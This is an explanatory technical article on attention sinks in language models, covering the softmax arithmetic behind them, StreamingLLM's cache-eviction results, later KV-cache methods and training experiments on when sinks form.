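# Attention sinks, StreamingLLM and the case for dedicated control tokens

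## How attention works and what an attention sink is

An attention sink is a token in a transformer that receives a large share of attention from most later tokens although its content is of little use to them. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, and attention is the operation that carries information from one place in a text to another inside them. In models that write from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, whatever it is. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon and used it to build StreamingLLM, a method for running a model on texts of millions of tokens with a fixed amount of memory. Later designers have deliberately put sinks into their models. Sinks are also relevant to a more speculative idea, that a model could have a token used only to adjust how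 it processes the rest of the text. Judging that idea requires understanding some of the arithmetic inside attention.

### Tokens, heads and the softmax

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a marker called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

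Within a layer, attention is the only step in which one token's vector can draw on another's. It runs in several heads side by side, each with its own trained matrices. For every token a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To settle how much the current token takes from token j, the head multiplies the current token's query with j's key (a dot product, divided by a constant) and gets a score s(j). The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

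w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(m)), with the sum running over every token m that the current token can see

output = Σ w(j)·v(j)

The current token's query and another token's key determine how much of that other token's value goes into a head's output. The layer then combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the current token's vector.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask. It sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and it is the only token visible to all the others. Xiao and colleagues think this visibility is why training turns the first tokens, rather than later ones, into sinks.

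The mask also saves computation. Because later tokens can't affect an earlier one, its keys and values never change as the text grows, so a model can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with each token and fills the memory in a long conversation. Discarding the oldest entries frees space, but the StreamingLLM experiments showed that this fails badly if the sink is among them.

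### Why a head cannot abstain

Suppose a token can attend to three others, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three were irrelevant and each score were ten points lower (−8, −9 and −10), the weights would be exactly the same, because the common factor exp(−10) cancels between numerator and denominator. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the weights sum to 1 even when none of the tokens is relevant.

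Miller (2023) called this a bug in his July essay, *Attention Is Off By One*. A specialised head will often have nothing to add at a given word, yet the formula makes it add something. Miller compared the heads to a democracy in which "abstention is disallowed". He wanted transformers to be easier to compress, and he blamed the softmax for the few very large internal numbers that make them hard to store at low precision. He proposed adding 1 to the denominator. In the example, the three weights would then sum to 0.92 when the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and to about 0.0005 when they are ten points lower, so the head would add almost nothing. As he noted, the added 1 amounts to an extra entry with a score of zero and a value of zero. The essay was an opinion piece and he had run no experiments, though designers have since tried several modified softmax formulas.

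Xiao and colleagues made a similar argument about models with the ordinary softmax. Such a model has no extra entry, so the spare attention weight has to go to a real token. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the attention head adds almost nothing to the output, which is nearly what Miller wanted.

### One equation for the sink

Single out one token and write a for its attention weight and v for its value. Let o be what the head would output if that token were absent, that is, the softmax average over the remaining tokens alone. Taking the token away leaves the numerator of every other weight as it was and shrinks the denominator to a fraction 1 − a of its size. So each remaining token's weight in the full computation is 1 − a times its weight in o, and

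head output = (1 − a)·o + a·v

The equation is exact. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive it for sinks with v set to zero, and call 1 − a an implicit gate. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) gives the full two-part version for prefix tuning, which adapts a finished model by training a few extra vectors placed before the text. In that version, a is the combined weight of all the prefix vectors, and v is the average of their values.

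Some numbers show what the equation implies. Let o have length 1.

- If v is zero, a = 0.1 gives 0.9·o and a = 0.9 gives 0.1·o. The direction is the same and the strength differs by a factor of nine.
- If v is as long as o, a = 0.1 gives 0.9·o + 0.1·v, which is mostly text. With a = 0.9 the output is 0.1·o + 0.9·v, which is mostly v.

If the value vector v is long, the head adds fixed content. The first token attends only to itself, so v does not depend on later tokens. If the first token is always the BOS token, v is the same for every text.

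When a is large, v must be very close to zero to contribute little to the output. The contribution of v relative to that of the text is a/(1 − a) times the ratio of the length of v to that of o. At a = 0.9, a/(1 − a) is 9, so a value one-twentieth as long as o still contributes almost half as much as all the text together (0.045 against 0.1). At a = 0.1, the same value contributes less than 1% as much as the text.

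Fu and colleagues tested how much v matters in practice. In several models, they found that the first token's value was far shorter than the values of later tokens. They then set it to zero in two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and ran nine benchmarks. When they did this only in heads that give the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average, scores barely changed. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.38, compared with 70.36 for the unmodified model. When they did it in every head, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 64.10, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. The larger Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing every head negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3-8B results. A more careful reading is that the model doesn't need v in heads with a strong sink, but uses information in the first token's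 value in at least some of the other heads.

Fu and colleagues rewrite the factor 1 − a in a form that shows what sets the gate. It is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the other tokens' combined score minus the sink's score, where the combined score is the logarithm of Σ exp(s) over those other tokens. If they score 2, 1 and 0, their combined score is 2.4. A sink score of 2.4 would then halve the output, 4.6 would cut it to a tenth, and 0.2 would leave nine-tenths of it.

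*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a prefix shrinks all the other attention weights by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Within a single layer, a token therefore cannot change which of the other tokens a head prefers just by taking attention. Preferences can still shift in higher layers, because a prefix's effect on one layer's output changes the queries, keys and values of the layers above. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) splits the effect of a prefix into the same two parts, a re-weighting of the original output and an added vector.

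### Defining and counting sinks

*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, from MIT HAN Lab, traces the word "sink" to graph theory, where it means a node in a directed graph that receives flow and passes none on. Strictly, the comparison fits only when the token's value vector v is near zero. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, a token must both draw very high attention and carry little information to count as a sink.

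For the attention half of the definition the usual measure is the sink rate, which Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced. For each head they average the weight that the tokens of a text give to the first token. The sink rate is the share of heads, across all layers, in which this average exceeds 0.3. On texts of 64 tokens, the length they settled on, a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.07, so the bar is roughly four times the even share. In ordinary text they found these rates:

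| Model | Sink rate, first token |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% |

When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of text, its attention sink rate was still 91.2%. This is good evidence that the first token's meaning has little to do with why it attracts attention.

This measure counts heads, so a rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of attention goes to the first token. Gu and colleagues concede that the 0.3 threshold has no principled basis. The rate also tends to fall as texts get longer, so rates are comparable only for texts of the same length. Under another criterion, described in the survey, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some multiple of the average token's total, such as 1,000. Since each token gives out a total of exactly 1, the average received is also 1, and at that multiple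 a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink.

### Sightings before and after the name

Researchers observed this pattern before it was called an attention sink. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) examined all 144 attention heads of BERT. BERT reads a whole passage at once, without a causal mask, and learns by filling in hidden words. The test data was 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, each with two separator tokens to mark where a paragraph ends. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received over half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Heads in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

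Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a no-op, a step in which the head adds almost nothing because its function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the attention from separators stays on the separators themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because their attention should then range over the whole passage.

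They tested this by computing how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's training loss. From layer 5 upwards, the effect is very small for weights on the separator, so they concluded that attending more or less to it hardly changes BERT's output. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a derivative with respect to one weight holds the other weights fixed. It therefore measures the effect of the separator's own contribution, a·v, but not of the factor 1 − a by which attention to the separator scales down the other tokens' contributions. The test is still good evidence that the separator's value matters little.

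Su and colleagues list where researchers have found sinks since:

- In BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on the separators and on the marker at the start.
- In left-to-right language models, on the first token and sometimes on full stops, line breaks or words with little meaning. This includes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks.
- In vision transformers, on image patches that show plain background.
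- In models that take both images and text, on the BOS token and on background patches.
- In diffusion transformers, which generate images and video, on a few tokens in the middle layers.
- In diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps, on positions that move as generation proceeds. Removing these sinks costs such models little.

The survey also covers scattered cases from robot control, audio and video models, and 3D reconstruction. Some of the sinks in vision and image generation seem to hold information, so they fit the definition poorly.

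### What it means for a token to modulate

A token has a modulatory role if it changes how the model processes other tokens without supplying content. The equation makes this fairly precise for a single head, where a token supplies content if a·v is large and modulates if a·v is small but a varies. The weight a must vary because a head that always gave 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a value of zero would behave exactly like a head with no sink and value vectors a tenth as long, which training could have produced without any special token.

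We can test whether a token modulates at all in a trained model by measuring a and v and by removing the token. It is a separate question whether a designer or user can choose a setting and get a predictable change in what the model does. For an ordinary sink, a depends on how the sink's score compares with the combined score of the other tokens, and it is recomputed in every head at every token. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such gates per token, and no person sets any of them. A BOS token that opens every text is always present, so there is no second setting to choose.

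Su and colleagues draw a related distinction between methods that keep the sinks a model has formed by itself and methods that train extra tokens to absorb or modulate attention in a controlled way. A control token is a designated token whose presence or setting a designer uses to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. It has to modulate attention and be settable.

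## StreamingLLM: keeping the first tokens in the cache

Removing a sink is a direct way to learn what it does. Xiao and colleagues first did this by accident, while trying to save memory. According to MIT HAN Lab, the lead author, Guangxuan Xiao, was an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, looking for a way to run a language model on conversations longer than its training texts. He tried the obvious fix of dropping the oldest tokens from the cache, but the model's output turned to nonsense as soon as the first few were gone.

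### Two limits on long texts

Each new token adds a key and a value to the KV cache in every head of every layer. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers. The cache therefore takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2 GB for 4,096 tokens and 2 TB for 4 million.

Models also fail on texts much longer than those they trained on, so unlimited memory wouldn't solve the problem. Llama-2, for example, trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. A likely cause is the way models represent word order. Llama-2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. MosaicML's MPT models use ALiBi, which lowers the score in proportion to that distance. Training covers only distances up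 to the length of the training texts, and in tests by Xiao and colleagues, neither scheme worked on texts far longer than that.

### Four options compared

Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of running a model on a long text. The perplexities below are for Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, the first in the PG-19 test set. T is the length of the text and L is the number of tokens in the window.

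| Method | What the model attends to | Computation grows with | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | All earlier tokens | T² | 5641 |
| Window attention | The last L tokens, from the cache | T·L | 5158 |
| Sliding window with recomputation | The last L tokens, computed afresh for every new token | T·L² | 5.43 |
| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones, from the cache | T·L | 5.40 |

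Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is computed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reversing the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 5.40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens, which corresponds to a probability of about 19% for the right one. A perplexity of 5158 corresponds to about 0.02%. Output at that level is useless, though the predictions are still better than guessing evenly over Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 32,000.

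Window attention and StreamingLLM both cached 1,024 tokens. Window attention kept the latest 1,024, while StreamingLLM kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. This change alone reduced perplexity from 5158 to 5.40.

Dense attention and window attention score almost equally badly, but probably for different reasons. Dense attention never loses the first token, but it fails because the distances between tokens grow beyond anything in training. In window attention, no distance exceeds 1,024, well within what Llama-2 trained on, so unfamiliar distances can't explain the failure. Window attention's perplexity jumps when the text outgrows the cache, and losing the first token alone is enough to cause the jump.

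Recomputation has neither problem. It treats the last L tokens as if they were a complete text, so the oldest token in the window can attend only to itself and presumably becomes the new sink. But the model has to process the whole window again for every token it generates.

### What eviction does to the softmax

If the sink in an attention head has a score of 5 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0, the softmax denominator is exp(5) + 10 × exp(0) = 148.4 + 10 = 158.4. The sink gets about 94% of the attention and each of the other tokens gets 0.63%. If the sink is evicted, the denominator falls to 10 and each remaining token gets 10%, about 16 times as much as before.

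The ten tokens keep the same weights relative to one another, but the strength of the head's output changes. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head used to add about 6% of the average of the ten values. It now adds the full average, although none of the ten tokens was a good match. Hugging Face's *Attention Sinks in LLMs for endless fluency* likewise explains that the attention that went to the first token spreads over all the others, so tokens that barely match the query get high weights.

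Evicting a sink with attention weight a multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.9. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 256 texts and measured the 4,096th token's attention weight on the first token. It was often above 0.5 in every layer except the bottom two, so evicting the first token would at least double the output of many heads.

The outputs of heads with a strong sink grow more than those of heads with a weak one. The layer adds these outputs together, so the sum changes direction as well as length, and every layer above receives vectors unlike those it received in training.

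Evicting the sink also removes whatever its value contributed to the output. We can't tell from the collapse in perplexity how much of the damage comes from losing this value and how much from losing the sink's term in the softmax denominator. Fu and colleagues later found that two Qwen3 models hardly need the value in heads with a strong sink, which suggests that the denominator matters more.

### The line-break test

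Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter because they carry information the model needs throughout, such as a book's title or language. They replaced the first four tokens with line breaks and kept those in the cache together with the 1,020 most recent tokens. Perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 for the original four tokens and 5158 when no initial tokens were kept. The model also still attended heavily to the line breaks.

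So the model needs some tokens in the opening positions, but they don't have to be the book's original words. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the absolute position of the first tokens matters more than their meaning. Gu and colleagues later measured a high sink rate on random tokens, which supports this conclusion.

However, Su and colleagues count delimiters among the tokens that can become sinks, so the line break may attract attention partly because it is a line break. Using four ordinary nouns instead would have been a cleaner test.

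"Position" also covers several properties. The first token has position number 0 and can attend only to itself, and every later token can attend to it. The line breaks replaced the original words in the same positions, so the test can't separate the effects of these properties. The test also doesn't explain the remaining gap between 5.40 and 5.60. The original words may have had a little useful content, or the gap may be specific to one model and one book.

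### The rolling cache, step by step

StreamingLLM changes how a finished model manages its cache and leaves the model's weights alone. For each new token it works as follows:

1. Compute the token's query, key and value in every head. Store the value, and store the key before RoPE has rotated it.
2. If the cache is full, delete the oldest entry other than the first four.
3. Number the entries by their place in the cache, starting from 0, and give the current token the next number.
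4. Rotate the query and all the cached keys according to these numbers.
5. Compute attention in the usual way and predict the next token.

Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, with tokens 4 and 5 evicted, and the model is decoding token 9. StreamingLLM assigns these eight tokens positions 0 to 7 instead of their original positions, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The model therefore processes the first four tokens and the recent ones as one continuous text.

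Dense attention fails when the distances between tokens exceed those the model saw in training. StreamingLLM avoids this by renumbering tokens by their position in the cache, so the distance can't exceed the size of the cache. With the original numbers, the four-millionth token would be four million positions away from the sink, in a model that never trained on distances above 4,096.

StreamingLLM stores keys in the cache before rotating them. Each eviction moves every later entry down one place, so a key rotated before storage would have an outdated position. ALiBi doesn't need this precaution, because the program can compute the distance penalties from the cache positions at each step.

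Earlier designs had also combined a local window with a few tokens that every token could attend to. Xiao and colleagues mention Longformer, BigBird and ETC, which all require training a new model, whereas StreamingLLM works on existing models without further training. They also acknowledge that Han and colleagues developed a similar design at about the same time, which restricts attention to the start of the text and the recent tokens and adjusts the distances between tokens.

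### How many tokens to keep

The choice of four first tokens comes from an experiment on 400,000 tokens of PG-19. Xiao and colleagues held the total size of the cache fixed, at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models, and varied how many of the places went to first tokens. The perplexities were:

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
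| None | 3359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

Keeping a single initial token recovers nearly all of the lost performance, even in Llama-2-7B. The other three models gain almost nothing from a second token, so the statement by Xiao and colleagues that one or two tokens don't achieve full recovery is true only of Llama-2-7B in these figures.

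Xiao and colleagues argue that several initial tokens must be kept because the models had no consistent first token in training. Llama-2's developers put a BOS token in front of each paragraph but cut the text into training samples afterwards, so most samples began with a more or less random token. Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by training small models with a dedicated sink token. Their explanation doesn't fully account for this table, because they say that the models in general lacked a consistent first token, yet Falcon, MPT and Pythia work with only one initial token.

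The damage from evicting the first tokens also varies widely between model families, even among models of similar size. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rises about 350-fold, while Falcon-7B's rises by about half, which is a clear decline but not a collapse.

### Four million tokens and a stream of questions

For the longest runs, Xiao and colleagues joined the 100 books of the PG-19 test set into one text. They ran ten models on more than 4 million tokens of it: three sizes of Llama-2 up to 70 billion parameters, three of Pythia, two of Falcon and two of MPT. Perplexity stayed level, apart from fluctuations where one book ended and the next began. For Llama-2, 4 million tokens is about a thousand times the length of a training text. On texts of 20,000 tokens, StreamingLLM's perplexity nearly matched that of recomputation.

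A level perplexity curve shows that the model stays fluent, but it is weak evidence of how well the model uses what it has read, because most words in a book are predictable from the few hundred before them. In tests of different cache sizes, having more text in view made little difference to perplexity, so perplexity can't reveal much forgetting either. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 9.73 with a cache of 512 tokens, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. MPT-7B got steadily worse, from 14.12 to 14.99, as the cache grew from 256 tokens to 2,048.

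Xiao and colleagues also tested whether models could answer questions in a long stream. They joined all the questions and answers of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and fed them to the chat versions of Llama-2 with a cache of 1,024 tokens. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. On the harder part of ARC, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
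|---|---|---|---|
| Each question on its own | 53.16 | 63.31 | 78.50 |
| Window attention, in a stream | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| StreamingLLM, in a stream | 55.03 | 65.61 | 80.20 |

On the ARC questions, dense attention ran out of memory. Window attention scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models were usually not producing a valid answer. StreamingLLM did slightly better than asking each question on its own, perhaps because the earlier questions still in the cache served as worked examples. Each ARC question is short and contains everything the model needs, so the test doesn't require the model to remember earlier text.

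Xiao and colleagues built StreamEval, a test that requires some memory. The model reads lines of information, each 23 tokens long, and gets a question after every ten lines. The answer is always 20 lines back. With StreamingLLM, models kept reasonable accuracy as the text approached 120,000 tokens. Dense attention failed once the text exceeded the training length, and window attention failed once the text exceeded the cache size.

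### The limit: evicted text is gone

StreamingLLM lets a model run indefinitely but does not extend its context. At any moment, the model can use only the first four tokens and the recent ones in its cache. If a user states a fact early in a conversation and asks about it after those tokens have left the cache, the model can't use them to answer.

Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this by moving the answers in StreamEval further away from the questions. They used a version of Llama-2-7B that other developers had adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy in per cent, for four cache sizes, was:

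| Distance to the answer | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 tokens | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 13,800 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

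The zeros begin exactly where the answer falls outside the cache. The cached keys and values were computed while older tokens were still visible, so in the higher layers they could have kept some information about text that has since been evicted. Any such information did not help with this task.

A larger cache holds text from further back, but the model doesn't use all of it well. With 16,384 tokens in the cache, accuracy was 77.65% for an answer 460 tokens back and 28.50% for one 13,800 tokens back. The larger cache also did worse than the smallest one at 460 tokens, although both contained the answer.

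Results on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, support the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B-chat on six of its datasets, four with questions about documents and two with summaries. The standard procedure for texts that are too long, cutting out the middle and keeping 1,750 tokens from each end, gave an average score of 24.9. StreamingLLM with four first tokens and 3,496 recent ones averaged 21.3. With 1,750 first tokens and 1,750 recent ones, the average rose to 24.5. Four tokens are enough to stabilise attention, but the instructions and facts at the start of a prompt are lost unless the cache keeps them too. Xiao and colleagues advise against using StreamingLLM to summarise long documents or answer questions about them, but recommend it for everyday conversation and other tasks that depend on recent text.

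### The speedup and its baseline

The best-known figure about StreamingLLM is a speedup of up to 22.2 times per token over the sliding window with recomputation. Xiao and colleagues timed both methods on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and 22.2 was the largest gain they found at any cache size. The gain is bigger for larger windows because recomputation's time per token grows with the square of the window size, while StreamingLLM's grows linearly. Both methods need about the same memory. StreamingLLM is no faster than plain window attention, since it does the same amount of work, but its output is better.

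A program could recompute the window much less often than once per token. It could let the cache grow for a few hundred tokens, drop the older part, process the rest once as a fresh text and carry on. This would take less computation per token and would give the model a new first token each time. Xiao and colleagues called recomputation for each token the only baseline with acceptable quality. They gave no timings for the less frequent version, over which StreamingLLM's speedup would be much smaller than 22.2 times.

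### Comparisons with later methods

These scores date from 2023. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the two models in *MomentKV* (2026), a paper on cache eviction, accept 128,000 and 256,000 tokens respectively, so ordinary conversations now seldom exceed a model's training length. Memory is still a constraint. Llama-3.1-8B shares each set of keys and values among four query heads, which cuts the cache to a quarter, but 128,000 tokens still need about 17 GB. Researchers have therefore concentrated on deciding which tokens to keep.

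H2O, also from 2023, is the most common reference point besides StreamingLLM. It keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far, called heavy hitters. A sink is a heavy hitter almost by definition, so H2O tends to keep the first token without a special rule. SnapKV uses the queries from a short stretch at the end of the prompt to choose which earlier tokens to keep.

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared these methods on eight reasoning benchmarks, in which the question is short and the model's answer is long. They extended SnapKV so that it repeats its selection every 128 tokens while the model writes, and called the result SnapKV-D. Each model answered 100 questions per benchmark, for each of two random seeds, and could write at most 2,048 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before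 answering, the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was:

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 6% | 25% | 39% | 56% |
| H2O | 37% | 53% | 62% | 61% |
| SnapKV-D | 72% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

With the full cache, the model scored 70%. StreamingLLM's low scores are unsurprising given its design. When the cache holds 128 tokens, StreamingLLM evicts the question soon after the model starts to reason, and the model has to continue without it. Liu and colleagues found that H2O and SnapKV-D keep more of the question's key words in the cache, which supports this explanation. On ReClor, which tests reasoning about written passages, StreamingLLM reached only 6% even with 512 tokens, compared with 51% for the full cache.

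By contrast, StreamingLLM lost little accuracy with a model that doesn't produce long reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 87% on GSM8K with StreamingLLM and a 512-token cache, and 88% with the full cache. Liu and colleagues also found that StreamingLLM was the best choice when the cache holds more than 1,024 tokens and the limit on answer length is low. StreamingLLM's accuracy seems to depend on whether the question is still in the cache when the model needs it.

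StreamingLLM needs less computation than H2O because it doesn't track attention scores. On GSM8K it produced 27 to 29 tokens per second, against 23 to 26 for H2O. Keeping the full cache gave nearly 31, so evicting tokens slowed generation on problems this short. Eviction saves time only when the text is long enough for the full cache to become slow.

StreamingLLM also does worse than H2O on long documents. *ReST-KV* (2026) and *DASH-KV* (2026) report seven pairs of LongBench averages for the two methods, across several models and settings, and H2O scores 2.2 to 5.6 points higher in every pair. Both papers propose rival methods, so the gains they report for those methods call for some caution, but neither has an obvious reason to favour H2O over StreamingLLM. DASH-KV's own method, which retrieves stored tokens when they become relevant, scored 7 to 15 points higher than StreamingLLM.

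These tests measure how well a method preserves facts from a long prompt, which StreamingLLM isn't designed to do. They are a fair guide to choosing a method for long documents, but they don't contradict the claim that keeping a few first tokens keeps a model stable. Most of them also provide the question before the method chooses which tokens to delete. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), which classes StreamingLLM as an early sliding-window approach, compresses the document before the question arrives. That is closer to a real conversation, where the next question isn't known in advance. It also removes an advantage from methods that choose tokens by their relevance to the question, which StreamingLLM never uses.

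As a complete method, then, StreamingLLM now serves mainly as a baseline. *Trust the Mass* (2026) still includes it in a large comparison in which each method may keep between 0.1% and 3.4% of the cache. The practice of protecting the sink has lasted better. *MomentKV* always keeps the first token and applies its selection to the rest. Su and colleagues describe several further uses:

- DuoAttention divides a model's heads into two groups. Heads that look up distant information keep the full cache, and heads that mostly attend to the first and latest tokens keep only those.
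- MInference speeds up the reading of long prompts by up to ten times by skipping most pairs of tokens, but always lets every token see the sink.
- KVQuant, IntactKV and other methods store the cache with as little as two bits per number but leave the sink tokens at full precision, because rounding errors there do the most harm.
- Rolling Forcing and Deep Forcing keep the first frames of a video in the cache while a model generates several minutes of it.

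All of these depend on knowing where the sinks are. Su and colleagues point out that a rule such as "keep the first four" can fail when a sink forms elsewhere in the text, and that searching for sinks during generation takes time and works poorly with the fastest attention software.

### Support in serving software

Software makers adopted StreamingLLM within months. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its Extension for Transformers in October 2023, Hugging Face to its Transformers library in December, and NVIDIA to its TensorRT-LLM library in January 2024. In December 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI used it to generate endless text on iPhones.

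In June 2025, a Hugging Face developer, gante (2025), in *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo*, moved the code for the sink cache out of the main library, after Hugging Face had marked it as deprecated. Users can still load it from a separate repository, Hugging Face's *sink_cache*, as a custom way of generating text. NVIDIA's *Long Sequences*, a guide to TensorRT-LLM, describes a circular cache that stores only the last N tokens and doesn't mention sinks. That set-up is plain window attention, though the library may still have an option for sinks elsewhere.

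In newer serving code, "attention sink" can also mean a trained value in each attention head, rather than a few tokens that stay in the cache. Models with such values, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, need a sink parameter in the routine that computes attention on the GPU. A code change on GitHub for SGLang, another serving library, adds attention-sink support by passing this kind of parameter.

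## Training experiments on when and where sinks form

The StreamingLLM tests used finished models, so they couldn't show why training produces a sink. To find out, Gu and colleagues trained dozens of small models from scratch, usually changing one thing at a time. Their paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers have since refined some of its findings and complicated others.

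### The test models

Each model follows the design of Llama-2 but has only about 60 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. It has 10 layers of 8 heads each. Training lasted 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The model trained on a sample of 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and went through it about four times. Gu and colleagues then measured the sink rate on 100 texts of 64 tokens, without a BOS token.

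The standard model has a sink rate of 18.18%, or about 15 of its 80 heads. A version with 1 billion parameters reaches 45.11%, and LLaMA2-7B reaches 92.5%. These experiments therefore study a weaker form of the phenomenon.

Gu and colleagues report one sink rate per setting, with no range. Changes that they regard as irrelevant give some idea of the noise. Different batch sizes gave sink rates between 16.19% and 18.18%, and different numbers of heads gave rates between 10.68% and 19.50% with no steady trend. A gap of a few points between two settings probably means little.

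### When sinks appear

A transformer learns its sink during training. In the standard run, the sink appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after one to two billion tokens, and keeps growing until the end.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, has a large effect:

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 32.23% | 3.70 |
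| 0.0004 (standard) | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

Validation loss is the logarithm of perplexity on text outside the training data, so lower is better. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks emerge once a model has trained effectively, though the model with the lowest loss in this table also has the fewest sinks. Some effective training seems necessary for sinks to form, but beyond that point the sink rate is a poor indicator of how well a model predicts.

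Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero, also affects the sink rate, which was 15.20% without it and 41.08% at five times the standard strength. At fifty times the standard strength, the model hardly learned anything and had no sink.

Sinks also don't form when training data is scarce. When models trained for the usual 20,000 steps on only 50 or 100 million tokens, repeated as needed, the sink rate stayed below 1%. In the slides for their ICLR talk, Gu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of unique data and say that overfitting, in which a model memorises its training texts, has little to do with it. Their evidence doesn't separate the two explanations very well, because the small-data models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when a sink would normally have formed.

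Larger models don't all form sinks at the same point in training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined checkpoints of three public models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu counts a head as a sink head if it attends to the first token at least 30 times as much as to a typical other position. In Pythia 1B, no head met this test at 1.1 billion training tokens. About 11% did at 6.3 billion and 58% at the end of training, which fits the timing in the small models reasonably well. In OLMo 1B, only 7% of heads qualified at 117 billion tokens, but 70% did at 264 billion. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, more than half of heads qualified by 419 billion.

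Xu describes OLMo's rise as a sharp transition, but those two checkpoints are 147 billion training tokens apart, so the change may have been gradual. Xu also treats the comparison of Pythia with OLMo as a test of the training data. The two models differ in other ways too, including the number of heads, so the data may not be the reason.

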